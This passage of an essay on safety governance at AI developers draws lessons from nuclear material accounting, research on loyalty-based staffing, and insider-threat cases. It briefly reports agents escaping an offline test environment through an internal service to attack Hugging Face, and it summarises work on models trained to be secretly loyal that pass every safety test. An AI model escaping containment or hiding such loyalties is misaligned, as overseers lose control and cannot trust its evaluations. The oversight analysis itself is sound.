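No plant can weigh its material perfectly, so a small difference is normal. If the measurement error for the whole balance has a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, the 0.8 kg shortfall is about 2.7 standard deviations (0.8 ÷ 0.3). If no material were missing, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about once in 260 balances.

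A shortfall this large is a reason to investigate but does not prove theft. Material may have stuck to the inside of a pipe, or a clerk may have entered the wrong weight. An agency that checked 100 such balances a year would have a 32% chance of seeing at least one shortfall this large even if every plant was honest and accurate.

A thief could take 0.2 kg a month, which is less than the monthly measurement error of 0.3 kg. After a year, 2.4 kg would be missing. If the errors in different months were independent, the error in the yearly total would be about 1.0 kg (0.3 × √12), so the loss would be 2.3 standard deviations. Adding up the monthly balances makes a slow theft easier to detect, but by then it has gone on for a year.

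A dishonest operator could write down 105.0 kg instead of 104.2, and the books would balance. The inspectors therefore weigh some of the material themselves, and the operator doesn't know in advance which containers they will pick. Suppose the plant keeps its stock in 50 containers and has falsified the weights of five. An inspector who picks ten at random has a 69% chance of choosing at least one of the five, and each of those would weigh about 0.16 kg less than recorded, which a good scale should easily detect.

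Inspectors can also check a plant's records against those of other plants. If a plant reports shipping 15.0 kg of material, the receiving plant should have recorded about the same amount, so a plant that reports a false figure would need an accomplice at the other plant. Inspectors can leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

Outsiders can do all this without judging anyone's motives or knowing the plant as well as its engineers do, because material that leaves one place has to be somewhere else. But the method depends on access. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors asked to visit two more sites, but North Korea refused, and they could not force it to let them in. A balance also cannot reveal material that was never recorded, which is how Iraq ran a secret weapons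 programme before 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites.

### What an AI developer could reconcile

An AI developer's computing time is probably the closest equivalent to a stock of nuclear material, because chip time used for one job can't be used for another. If Larkfield has 10,000 chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours to use in a 30-day month. It might record 5.0 million for training, 1.5 million for customers, 0.2 million for safety tests and 0.3 million lost to idle time and repairs, for a total of 7.0 million. The missing 0.2 million would keep about 278 chips busy all month, enough for an auditor to ask whether someone had run an experiment that the safety staff did not know about.

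Outsiders could compare the number of chips with the manufacturer's deliveries and, more roughly, with the electricity bill. They could also pick jobs at random and check that work labelled as customer service was for customers. As in Iraq, these checks would miss a data centre that the company had not declared.

A balanced account of computing time would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself had started the test in which the agents were running. Network traffic would have been a better measure. An environment without an internet connection should exchange no data with the outside world, so any such traffic is a discrepancy. But the agents got out through an internal software service, whose ordinary traffic might have hidden theirs. An auditor would have had to know about that route and measure it separately.

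The model itself is much harder to account for. A theft of 0.8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 0.8 kg short, but a developer still has the original after a thief copies its model. Larkfield could keep a register of authorised copies and search its own computers for others, but it can't search the thief's. It would have to catch the copy as it left, by limiting and measuring how much data leaves the systems that store the model.

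Safety tests are easier to reconcile, provided that a system outside the research division's control numbers each attempt as it starts. Suppose the log shows 140 attempts on a new model, and the evaluators report results for 100 and give reasons for cancelling 25. The auditor can then ask about the other 15. This would expose a team that repeated a test until it got the result it wanted, or quietly dropped the worst results. A similar count could show how many staff warnings managers had received, settled and passed to the board.

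In Larkfield's disputed release, the directors could also have seen from the log that 3 of the 8 successful attacks had been removed before the final count, though not whether the research lead was right to exclude them. For disputes like this, Larkfield would do better to copy the Navy and give the decision to someone who has no launch date to meet.

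## Does choosing staff for loyalty undermine a safety unit?

A reviewer who has no launch deadline may still owe her job to someone who does. If Larkfield's chief executive filled the Release Assurance Office with people who would always side with him, the office could keep its budget and its access to test results and the board, and still approve whatever he wanted. Loyalty-based staffing means choosing people for their attachment to a leader or faction above competence or impartiality. Economists have modelled it in dictatorships, and finance researchers have measured something close to it in American companies. There is much less evidence from AI developers.

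### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre adviser

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin tried to explain why dictators so often appoint mediocre people. In their model, a dictator chooses a close adviser, the vizier, knowing that an enemy may try to buy the adviser's help in a plot. The adviser learns something about how weak the dictator is and decides whether to join. If the plot fails, the dictator punishes the adviser. Competence in the model means the ability to judge accurately whether the plot would succeed.

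Advisers in the model have no natural loyalty and decide whether to join a plot by comparing the reward with the risk. As an invented example, suppose that half of all plots would succeed, and that a traitor gains 10 from a successful plot and loses 20 from a failed one. An adviser who can't tell a good moment from a bad one expects to lose 5 by joining (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20), so he stays loyal. An adviser whose judgement is right 90% of the time can wait until the dictator looks weak, when he expects to gain 7 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). With these figures, an adviser becomes dangerous once he is right more than two-thirds of the time.

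The dictator therefore has a reason to choose someone less able, even though he will get worse advice. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators give up the most competence. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them later called the work a "toy model" and said such models are often impractical for precise forecasts.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add that repression makes a ruler safer from day to day but makes losing power worse for him. He then cares even more about loyalty, and his decisions get worse because better-informed subordinates can't stop them. Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016) instead lets subordinates choose how loyal to be and considers their prospects elsewhere. Good safety researchers can usually find another job, so a leader who wanted obedience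 might prefer people who could not.

The model only partly fits a company. A chief executive can dismiss a disloyal employee but can't execute her, so she risks less by betraying him. The board also has a legal duty to judge the chief executive, and an employee who brings the directors damaging evidence helps them do that. A chief executive also has his own reasons to want able safety staff, because a disaster could ruin the company. He should be most tempted to choose loyalists when he fears losing his job or a launch more than he fears an accident.

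### Executives and directors who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Loyalty inside a company is hard to measure, so researchers count appointments. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006. For each year, they recorded the share of the four most senior executives below the chief executive who were appointed during the chief executive's tenure, and the same share for directors. They then tested whether these shares were linked to 309 cases of alleged fraud that named the chief executive.

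*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* (Long, 2015) compares companies where the chief executive was in office for all of these appointments with companies where the chief executive was in office for none, and reports substantial effects.

| Appointed during the chief executive's tenure | Likelihood of fraud | Likelihood of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All four top executives, compared with none | 20% higher | 12% lower |
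| All directors, compared with none | 19% higher | 14% lower |

The drop in detection partly hides the rise in fraud. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies commit fraud and outsiders detect half of the cases, or 50. If appointing loyal executives raised the number of frauds to 120 and cut the detection rate to 44%, outsiders would detect about 53. Fraud would have risen by 20% but known cases by only about 6%, so someone who judged a company's staffing by its public scandals would miss most of the harm.

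Nobody can count undetected frauds directly, however. Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often companies commit fraud and how often it is detected, and their results depend on how well the model separates the two. A dishonest chief executive may also replace colleagues in order to cheat, which creates a selection problem like the one in the research on banks. An earlier summary, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014), describes how they addressed this by using deaths among executives and directors, which open posts at times the chief executive did not choose. They still found the link with fraud when they did this.

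Executives' earlier ties to the chief executive, through a shared university, employer or club, mattered much less and made no clear difference to fraud or its detection. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel more loyal to someone who gave them a job than to someone they merely know. A company that asks its safety reviewers to declare friendships with executives, but lets those executives appoint them, would be checking for the weaker tie.

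Of the usual safeguards that Khanna and colleagues examined, only an independent audit committee reduced the harm. This supports giving a safety unit access to directors who do not depend on the chief executive. Long cautions that the large accounting frauds in the data began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on company accounts, so the effects may be smaller today.

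Directors can be formally independent and still depend on the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. They examined about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% of all directors were co-opted.

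Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten, and that it almost disappeared on a fully co-opted board. Chief executives with three more co-opted directors also earned about 7% more, or $345,000 a year, without their pay depending more closely on results. Their companies invested about 3% more in buildings and equipment, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of following each one over time.

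The share of formally independent directors had no clear effect on dismissals. Independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors. Closer monitoring was associated with independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive took office.

A 2002 rule change allowed a stronger test. The main American stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new directors, who all counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. Co-option therefore rose because of the rule rather than the chief executive's choice, and the results were broadly the same. The reform was meant to make boards more independent, but it may have made some less so. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it responded to a scandal by letting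 its chief executive pick a new panel of outside experts.

Other research on co-option is mixed. *Board co‐option and corporate environmental orientation* lists studies that link it to more misconduct and a higher risk of default, but also to more innovation. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* attributes the innovation to managers taking more chances when a failed project won't cost them their jobs. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found weaker environmental performance at companies with more co-option, especially in industries where, as in AI development, outsiders know much less than insiders.

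Formal independence still seems worthwhile. Lehigh University's *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct* describes a combined analysis of 135 studies covering nearly 80,000 companies, which found that independent boards protect against misconduct. This does not necessarily contradict Coles and colleagues, who measured dismissals, pay and investment, since a director may be willing to stop a crime but reluctant to fire the person who invited her onto the board.

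These studies also can't show whether a loyal board makes a company less safe. A chief executive who wanted to delay a dangerous model might need directors who would not fire him when the shares fell. Loyal directors give him more freedom, and the effect on safety depends on how he uses it.

The date of an appointment is also only a rough sign of loyalty. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Sam Altman became chief executive, so she would count as co-opted, yet she voted to remove him in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive has led the company since it was founded, so every outside director would count as co-opted, including any chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For a safety unit, recording who proposed each member and who could have rejected the choice would be better.

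### Personal rule in Iraq's and Libya's nuclear programmes

Companies rarely let researchers see how loyalty-based staffing affects technical work, but weapons programmes under personal rule give some indication. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Jacques Hymans (2012) writes that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had failed, and that the successful ones had generally taken far longer than expected. He argues that rulers often ruined their own projects by interfering in technical work and undermining the scientists' professionalism.

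Iraq is one of his main cases. Saddam Hussein's government imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of the country's leading nuclear physicists, after he spoke up for an arrested colleague, and released him in 1981 to help build a bomb. Saddam later gave control of the programme to his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who pressed the scientists for quick results. Kamel proved disloyal in 1995, when he fled to Jordan and told United Nations inspectors about Iraq's weapons.

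Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares the nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya, drawing on archives and interviews with scientists and officials. She puts more weight on the strength of the state. Leaders who weaken institutions to protect their own power may later have nobody able to run a complicated project or tell them honestly how it is going. Iraq came fairly close to a bomb, but Libya never did, and Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much more of the state there. She also doubts that the two leaders controlled their programmes as closely as outsiders assumed.

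Hymans blames interference, while Braut-Hegghammer also describes leaders who could not supervise their scientists properly. The two problems can occur together. A leader who punishes bad news will hear less of it, and may then interfere more because he no longer trusts what he hears.

A nuclear weapons programme can succeed under personal rule. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run his secret police, in charge of the Soviet bomb project, and it tested a weapon in 1949. Iraq and Libya also faced obstacles unrelated to staffing. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Gulf War ended most of Iraq's programme ten years later.

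Both books explain whether a country built a bomb, not how safely it did so. A weapons project that fails because it is badly run may be good for everyone else. The lesson for AI developers is therefore only that people who fear a leader may withhold technical bad news from him, which is the kind of news a safety unit exists to deliver.

AI developers might also favor loyalty more when staffing safety than when staffing research. If a chief executive appointed a weak head of research, the company's models would fall behind competitors within months, but a weak head of safety might cause no trouble for years and could make launches easier in the meantime. Good models are therefore no evidence that the chief executive avoided choosing safety staff for loyalty.

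### What is known about AI developers

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Before he returned days later, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, according to *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, a May 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer.

The signatures show what employees demanded but not why. Some may have admired Altman, and others may have thought the board had explained itself badly. Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Someone who signed to protect her savings was not necessarily loyal to Altman and might still report a dangerous model, though she might hesitate if the report threatened the next share sale.

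The board's attempt also resembles Egorov and Sonin's model in one respect. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. He knew a great deal about the leader he wanted to remove, but he and his fellow directors badly misjudged whether the staff would accept the removal. A leader who survives such an attempt has reason to value loyalty more, though whether Altman did so is a matter of inference.

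Critics most often cite departures as evidence. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024. In December 2023, ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, were credited with announcing a grant programme for the Superalignment team. Transformer found that only three of them were still at OpenAI five months later.

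Four of those who left, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, appear not to have signed the letter, though Leike did call on the board to resign. Their departures are weak evidence of a purge of dissenters, because Transformer found these names by looking at people who had left. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, so roughly 38 did not sign. We can't tell whether non-signers left faster than other employees without knowing what happened to all of them.

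The departures also had different causes. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Leike resigned after long disagreements about the company's priorities. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and said he had given up shares to remain free to criticise it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is equally hard to interpret because the two sides disagree about the reason.

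A safety unit can become more loyal to its leader even if he never dismisses a critic, because the people who trust him least have the most reason to leave. The effect on the directors who rely on the unit's findings is much the same as if he had dismissed his critics. Directors would learn more from comparing the views of those who left with those of the people who stayed than from asking whether each departure was voluntary.

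Employees who own shares have a financial interest in the company's value. If most employees believe that the company would be worth much less without its chief executive, that interest becomes hard to separate from loyalty to him. At OpenAI in 2023, employees who wanted to protect their shares and employees who were devoted to Altman both had reason to sign the letter calling for his reinstatement.

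The promotions are even weaker evidence that OpenAI chooses staff for loyalty. It promoted Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain in July 2026, which shows only that it knew them. It had recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic earlier that year, and Paul Christiano, who joined the board's safety committee in September, had left OpenAI in 2021 along with several other safety-minded employees. A company with a strict loyalty test would be unlikely to have chosen either of them. OpenAI has not published the criteria for these appointments or the names of other candidates, and outsiders would need both to judge whether it favours loyalists.

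The inquiry into Altman's conduct could have settled some of these questions. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. But Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. An employee who believed that the company rewarded loyalty could not have told them so in confidence.

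### The case for trust and shared beliefs

A developer can't give its most sensitive files to people it doesn't trust. A safety reviewer may learn how to make a model help with a biological weapon, or how to steal the model. The company is entitled to ask whether she can keep a secret, and vetting is a reasonable way to find out. But someone who keeps secrets can still tell the board that the chief executive is wrong. Larkfield could have its security staff decide whether a candidate is trustworthy, without asking them or the chief executive whether the candidate supports his plans.

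Trust also saves time, because a chief executive who believes that his safety chief wants the company to succeed may accept her objection without an argument. He may treat the same objection from a known opponent as an attack. Jared Kaplan probably had this advantage when he became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, because he was a co-founder of the company.

Safety staff can also be loyal to one another. Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI know each other through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head joined OpenAI's board. Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy. The people who left OpenAI in 2021 included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

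Executives may therefore suspect that a warning from safety staff reflects a shared ideology, or the interests of a funder or a rival. Such ties do not make the warning wrong. People usually choose safety work because they think the danger is real, just as doctors who study tobacco tend to think that smoking is harmful. It would be a problem if reviewers decided before testing a model that it was too dangerous, or softened their criticism of an organisation that shared their funder.

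Larkfield could check for both kinds of bias by asking reviewers to write down, before testing, which results would persuade them that the model was safe or that it was dangerous. It could then compare their forecasts with what happened later. A reviewer whose errors always lean toward what the chief executive prefers may be a loyalist, and one whose errors always lean the other way may belong to a faction. This comparison works better for common problems, such as attacks on a model's safeguards, than for catastrophes that nobody has seen.

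Replacing one faction with another would not make a safety unit impartial. If a chief executive removed every reviewer with ties to effective altruism and appointed his own allies, the unit would be at least as biased as before, and its bias would suit him better.

### How appointments can decide a vote

A few appointments can be enough to control a decision. Suppose three Larkfield employees decide by majority vote whether to release a model, and 10% of eligible employees would put the chief executive's wishes first. If Larkfield draws the three at random from a large pool, the chance that at least two are loyalists is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

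The chief executive can change this without choosing everyone. If half of the people he appoints would put his wishes first, loyalists have a majority 50% of the time. If he picks two people he can rely on, loyalists always have a majority. The last column of the table shows how often all three would be loyalists, leaving nobody to object.

| How Larkfield fills the panel | Loyalists have a majority | All three are loyalists |
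|---|---|---|
| It draws all three at random | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| The chief executive picks one loyalist, and it draws the other two | 19% | 1% |
| The chief executive appoints all three, and each has a 50% chance of being a loyalist | 50% | 12.5% |
| The chief executive picks two loyalists, and it draws the third | 100% | 10% |

Larkfield could therefore limit the damage by letting any one member send a disputed release to the board. Even if the chief executive picked two loyalists, the third member would be free to object nine times out of ten. This would work only if the directors took a lone objector seriously, and they might stop if the same person objected to every release.

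A random draw protects the panel only while loyalists are rare in the pool. If half of the non-loyalists left, the share of loyalists would rise from 10% to about 18%, and their chance of a majority on the panel from 2.8% to about 9%, even if the chief executive appointed no one. Similarly, if 60% of eligible safety staff shared a belief that settled the question in advance, they would have a majority about 65% of the time.

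Random selection also tends to produce a less competent panel. Few employees can judge whether a test for biological weapons was adequate, and a panel drawn from the whole company might include none of them. Larkfield could instead draw at random from a list of qualified people, as long as the chief executive did not decide who was qualified.

### Replacing staff with AI systems

A chief executive who wants a loyal safety unit has so far had to rely on people, who can change their minds. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they have sometimes refused. With advanced AI, a leader could put loyalists in key posts and then replace much of the remaining staff with AI systems that obey only him.

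Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. The head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to him. The models could pass every safety test and act on that loyalty only after the government or the army starts using them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with the seizure of a state, and they describe what future systems might allow, not something that has happened.

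The argument applies on a smaller scale to a safety unit. Developers already use AI to monitor other models, and using it to review test results would be cheaper than hiring more experts. But if the company trained a model to favour the chief executive, every copy would share that bias, so adding copies would not make the review more independent. An AI reviewer also has no career outside the company and can't resign in protest.

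An AI reviewer might still be more impartial than a person who holds $1 million of the developer's shares. It could also read every test result, while an employee has time for only a sample. Its impartiality would depend largely on who can change its training and instructions, and whether anyone else would notice a change.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers adopt and enforce rules against misuse by their leaders, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so no small group has sole access. They want governments to increase oversight of AI projects, set principles for their own use of advanced AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

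The audits would be the hardest to carry out well. A model with a secret loyalty might behave normally in every test, so auditors would need to examine its training data and the records of who changed it. If the chief executive chose the auditors, he could weaken the audits just as he could weaken the safety unit. Wider access to the systems reduces one person's power but gives more people the chance to steal or misuse them.

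Larkfield could apply the idea of independent suppliers by having another developer's model repeat a random sample of its own model's reviews. Larkfield's chief executive would have had no part in training that other model. Larkfield would need to run it on its own computers to keep its test results from a competitor, and someone outside the chief executive's control would still have to read the cases where the two models' reviews differ.

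## What have weapons programmes learned about insiders and controls on key people?

Even a developer that never chose people for loyalty would have to trust those it hired. An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access will steal, sabotage or cover something up. Since the 1940s, weapons programmes have dealt with this threat through key-personnel controls, which are rules for people in sensitive posts, such as vetting, shared authorisation, rotation and removal of access.

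An employee may copy a model's files for a competitor or sabotage a safety test. A checker may also misuse the access that checking requires. At Larkfield, an evaluator who tests a model without its safeguards can get answers from it that no customer could, and a security officer who reads the access logs knows which thefts would not show up in them. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in a database of guarded non-nuclear sites, according to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014).

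A security office may also target critics, for instance by searching a safety researcher's messages until it finds a rule the researcher has broken. Stricter controls on staff make theft harder, but they also give the office more rules to use against critics.

### Screening people and pairing them

The United States screens people for nuclear weapons duty through the Personnel Reliability Program. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), the program covers people who work with the weapons, the systems for commanding them and the materials that control their use, and trainees must also be certified. A certifying official, usually a commander or someone the commander has chosen, interviews each candidate and reviews their background investigation, medical history and service record.

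Screening continues after certification. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2012) requires continuous evaluation of everyone involved in nuclear operations. Supervisors and colleagues have to report heavy drinking, serious debts or a sudden change in mood, and staff have to report their own problems. The Energy Department runs a similar programme for civilians who work with nuclear materials and recertifies them every year.

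The official can suspend someone from nuclear duty at once, sometimes for a reason as innocent as taking a strong painkiller after dental surgery, and restore them when the concern has passed. Decertification is more serious, though the US Department of the Navy's *Department of the Navy Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2016) includes a procedure for reinstatement. A brief suspension without blame should make colleagues more willing to report a concern, because they aren't ending anyone's career. But people who expect to lose their duties may hide a drinking problem or avoid seeing a psychiatrist.

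In the mid-1970s the armed services decertified about 5,000 people a year out of nearly 120,000, or roughly 4%. The economist Lloyd Dumas, using Defense Department figures, counted about 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990. Drug abuse was a common reason. These figures show that commanders were willing to use the programme, but not how much harm it prevented, since nobody knows what those people would have done if they had stayed.

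The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together to carry out a sensitive step. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. Each officer also has to know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, because a partner who doesn't understand the work provides little protection.

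The two-person rule is weaker than it seems because a thief may be able to corrupt an honest partner. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would steal and Larkfield pairs people at random. The chance that both are thieves is one in a million. But if a thief could bribe, deceive or frighten an honest partner one time in 20, the chance that a pair would steal is about one in 10,000, or 100 times higher. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database.

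There is no public record of an insider stealing or setting off an American nuclear weapon. Personnel controls are only part of the reason, because guards and coded locks also protect the weapons, and few people would attempt such a thing. The controls have been less effective at protecting knowledge and keeping staff honest about their own work.

### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and the next year he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

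Britain's security service had a report that Fuchs was a communist, but it came from Nazi Germany and the service gave it little weight. Britain also needed physicists. The Americans then relied on Britain's assurance instead of investigating Fuchs themselves.

Continuous observation would probably not have caught Fuchs. Colleagues found him quiet, hard-working and dependable, and a programme that screens for drinking, debt and instability might have rated him highly. A two-person rule would not have helped, because he passed on information he was authorised to know. Stricter limits on each scientist's access to information might have reduced the loss. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let scientists discuss each other's technical problems because he thought it would speed up the work, and Fuchs needed to understand the bomb's design to do his job.

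American codebreakers found evidence of Klaus Fuchs's spying in Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950. Britain had earlier trusted him to help protect the same secrets he had given away. In 1947 he attended a conference in Washington where the wartime allies discussed which atomic research they could publish.

A safety researcher who understands how a model works can likewise carry that understanding out in her head. Developers can control copies of a model much more tightly than they can control ideas.

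### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

The officers who launch American nuclear missiles had all passed the reliability screening and worked in pairs, but many of those at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana cheated on their monthly exams. The Air Force found out by accident, when investigators looking into drug possession discovered that an officer had texted exam answers to others.

The Air Force announced in January 2014 that it had discovered the cheating, and soon suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and said nothing. The pass mark was 90%, and most of those who cheated could probably have reached it honestly, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions and treated anything below 100% as a failure.

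The two-person rule did not help because both partners wanted perfect scores and neither wanted to report a friend. Commanders could not tell from the exam results whether crews knew their procedures. The Air Force removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force also made the exams pass or fail, a sensible change because it reduced the reason to cheat.

An AI developer could create the same problem by rewarding evaluators for finishing on time with no failed tests. A second evaluator under the same bonus scheme would not help much.

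### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

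Ivins helped the FBI's inquiry by examining material from the letters, advising investigators on anthrax and giving them samples from his own laboratory. If he was guilty, the perpetrator was advising the FBI on the evidence. He could also work alone in the laboratory at night, which a two-person rule would have prevented.

Bunn and Sagan treat Ivins as the likely culprit and think he may have wanted to draw attention to the danger of anthrax, not to kill. A background check that looked for sympathy with terrorists would have found nothing. But Ivins had serious psychiatric problems, and a panel of experts later said these should have kept him from working with anthrax.

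But the case against Ivins never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores in the letters resembled those in a flask that Ivins kept, but many other people had access to that material. Some colleagues doubted that he could have dried so many spores in the laboratory without anyone noticing. In 2014 congressional auditors criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The FBI's other evidence, including Ivins's late hours and some misleading statements he made, was circumstantial.

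The FBI had earlier wrongly focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and in 2008 the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Both men's cases suggest that investigators should get their technical advice from people who had no access to the material. That is difficult in a small field, and at an AI developer the people best able to investigate a sabotaged test may be the ones who ran it.

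### Why controls on insiders fail

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies. The table shows five of the controls they discuss.

| Control | Where it failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | A nuclear plant in Podolsk, Russia, 1992 | The man who stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium had been a trusted employee for many years. |
| Two managers needed to open a vault | Northern Bank, Northern Ireland, 2004 | Thieves allegedly took both managers' families hostage. |
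| Reports of worrying behaviour | The US Army, before the Fort Hood shooting in 2009 | Officers gave the gunman good appraisals and left his next base to deal with him. |
| Intrusion alarms | The Y-12 nuclear site, Tennessee, 2012 | A new system gave ten times as many false alarms, and guards stopped checking them. |
| Mock attacks to test the guards | Y-12, until 2003 | The security contractor told guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. |

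The mock attacks at Y-12 failed as tests for much the same reason as the exams at Malmstrom. The contractor earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its scores, and its managers knew the plans for each exercise. Developers who hire people to attack their security should therefore hide the timing and targets from the team they are testing.

Organisations that see their staff as an elite are especially likely to miss an insider. Bunn and Sagan contrast these organisations with casinos and diamond mines, which assume that some employees will steal. AI developers resemble the elite organisations more than the casinos, because they hire a small number of highly paid people who often believe in the company's mission.

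Warning signs are easier to recognise after the harm is done. In one study of computer sabotage, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. This finding is of limited use for prevention because the study started with saboteurs and does not show how many other employees behaved just as oddly and never harmed anyone.

The same study found that 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a demotion or dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that visibly lead to action, which they consider cheap and effective. At an AI developer, letting safety researchers take concerns directly to the board would also improve security, because people who have been heard have less reason to leak or take revenge.

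Like accident investigations, these cases show how controls fail but not how often. Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection and realistic tests of each, but concede that good tests are hard to run. Guards behave differently when they know about a test, and somebody may get hurt if they don't know.

### When a security office targets a critic

After the war, Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research, and argued against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission took away his security clearance, after a review board found him loyal but voted two to one against him.

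The commission had some grounds for concern. Oppenheimer had communist friends and relatives, and he admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known most of this for years and continued to trust him. The charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was an old opponent, and the FBI passed him information from its surveillance of Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

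In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department cancelled the 1954 decision against him because the process had been unfair. His case shows that it can be hard to prove a security office has punished dissent, because the person may have broken a rule that the office would have overlooked in someone else. The same difficulty arises with the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

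Larkfield could test for selective enforcement by comparing how often security investigates critics and other employees for the same conduct. Suppose 200 employees sent confidential files to personal accounts last year, including ten who had criticised a release. If security investigated five of the ten critics and 19 of the other 190 employees, it investigated half of the critics and a tenth of everyone else. The critics might have sent more sensitive files, but the security office would have to show that.

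### Thefts at AI developers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software the company uses to train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded the pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023 while arranging to work for one Chinese company and founding another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

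A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts.

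The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. According to the indictment, Google's investigators first questioned Ding in December 2023, about 19 months after he began. Google did eventually detect the theft, but a more careful thief might have taken longer to find.

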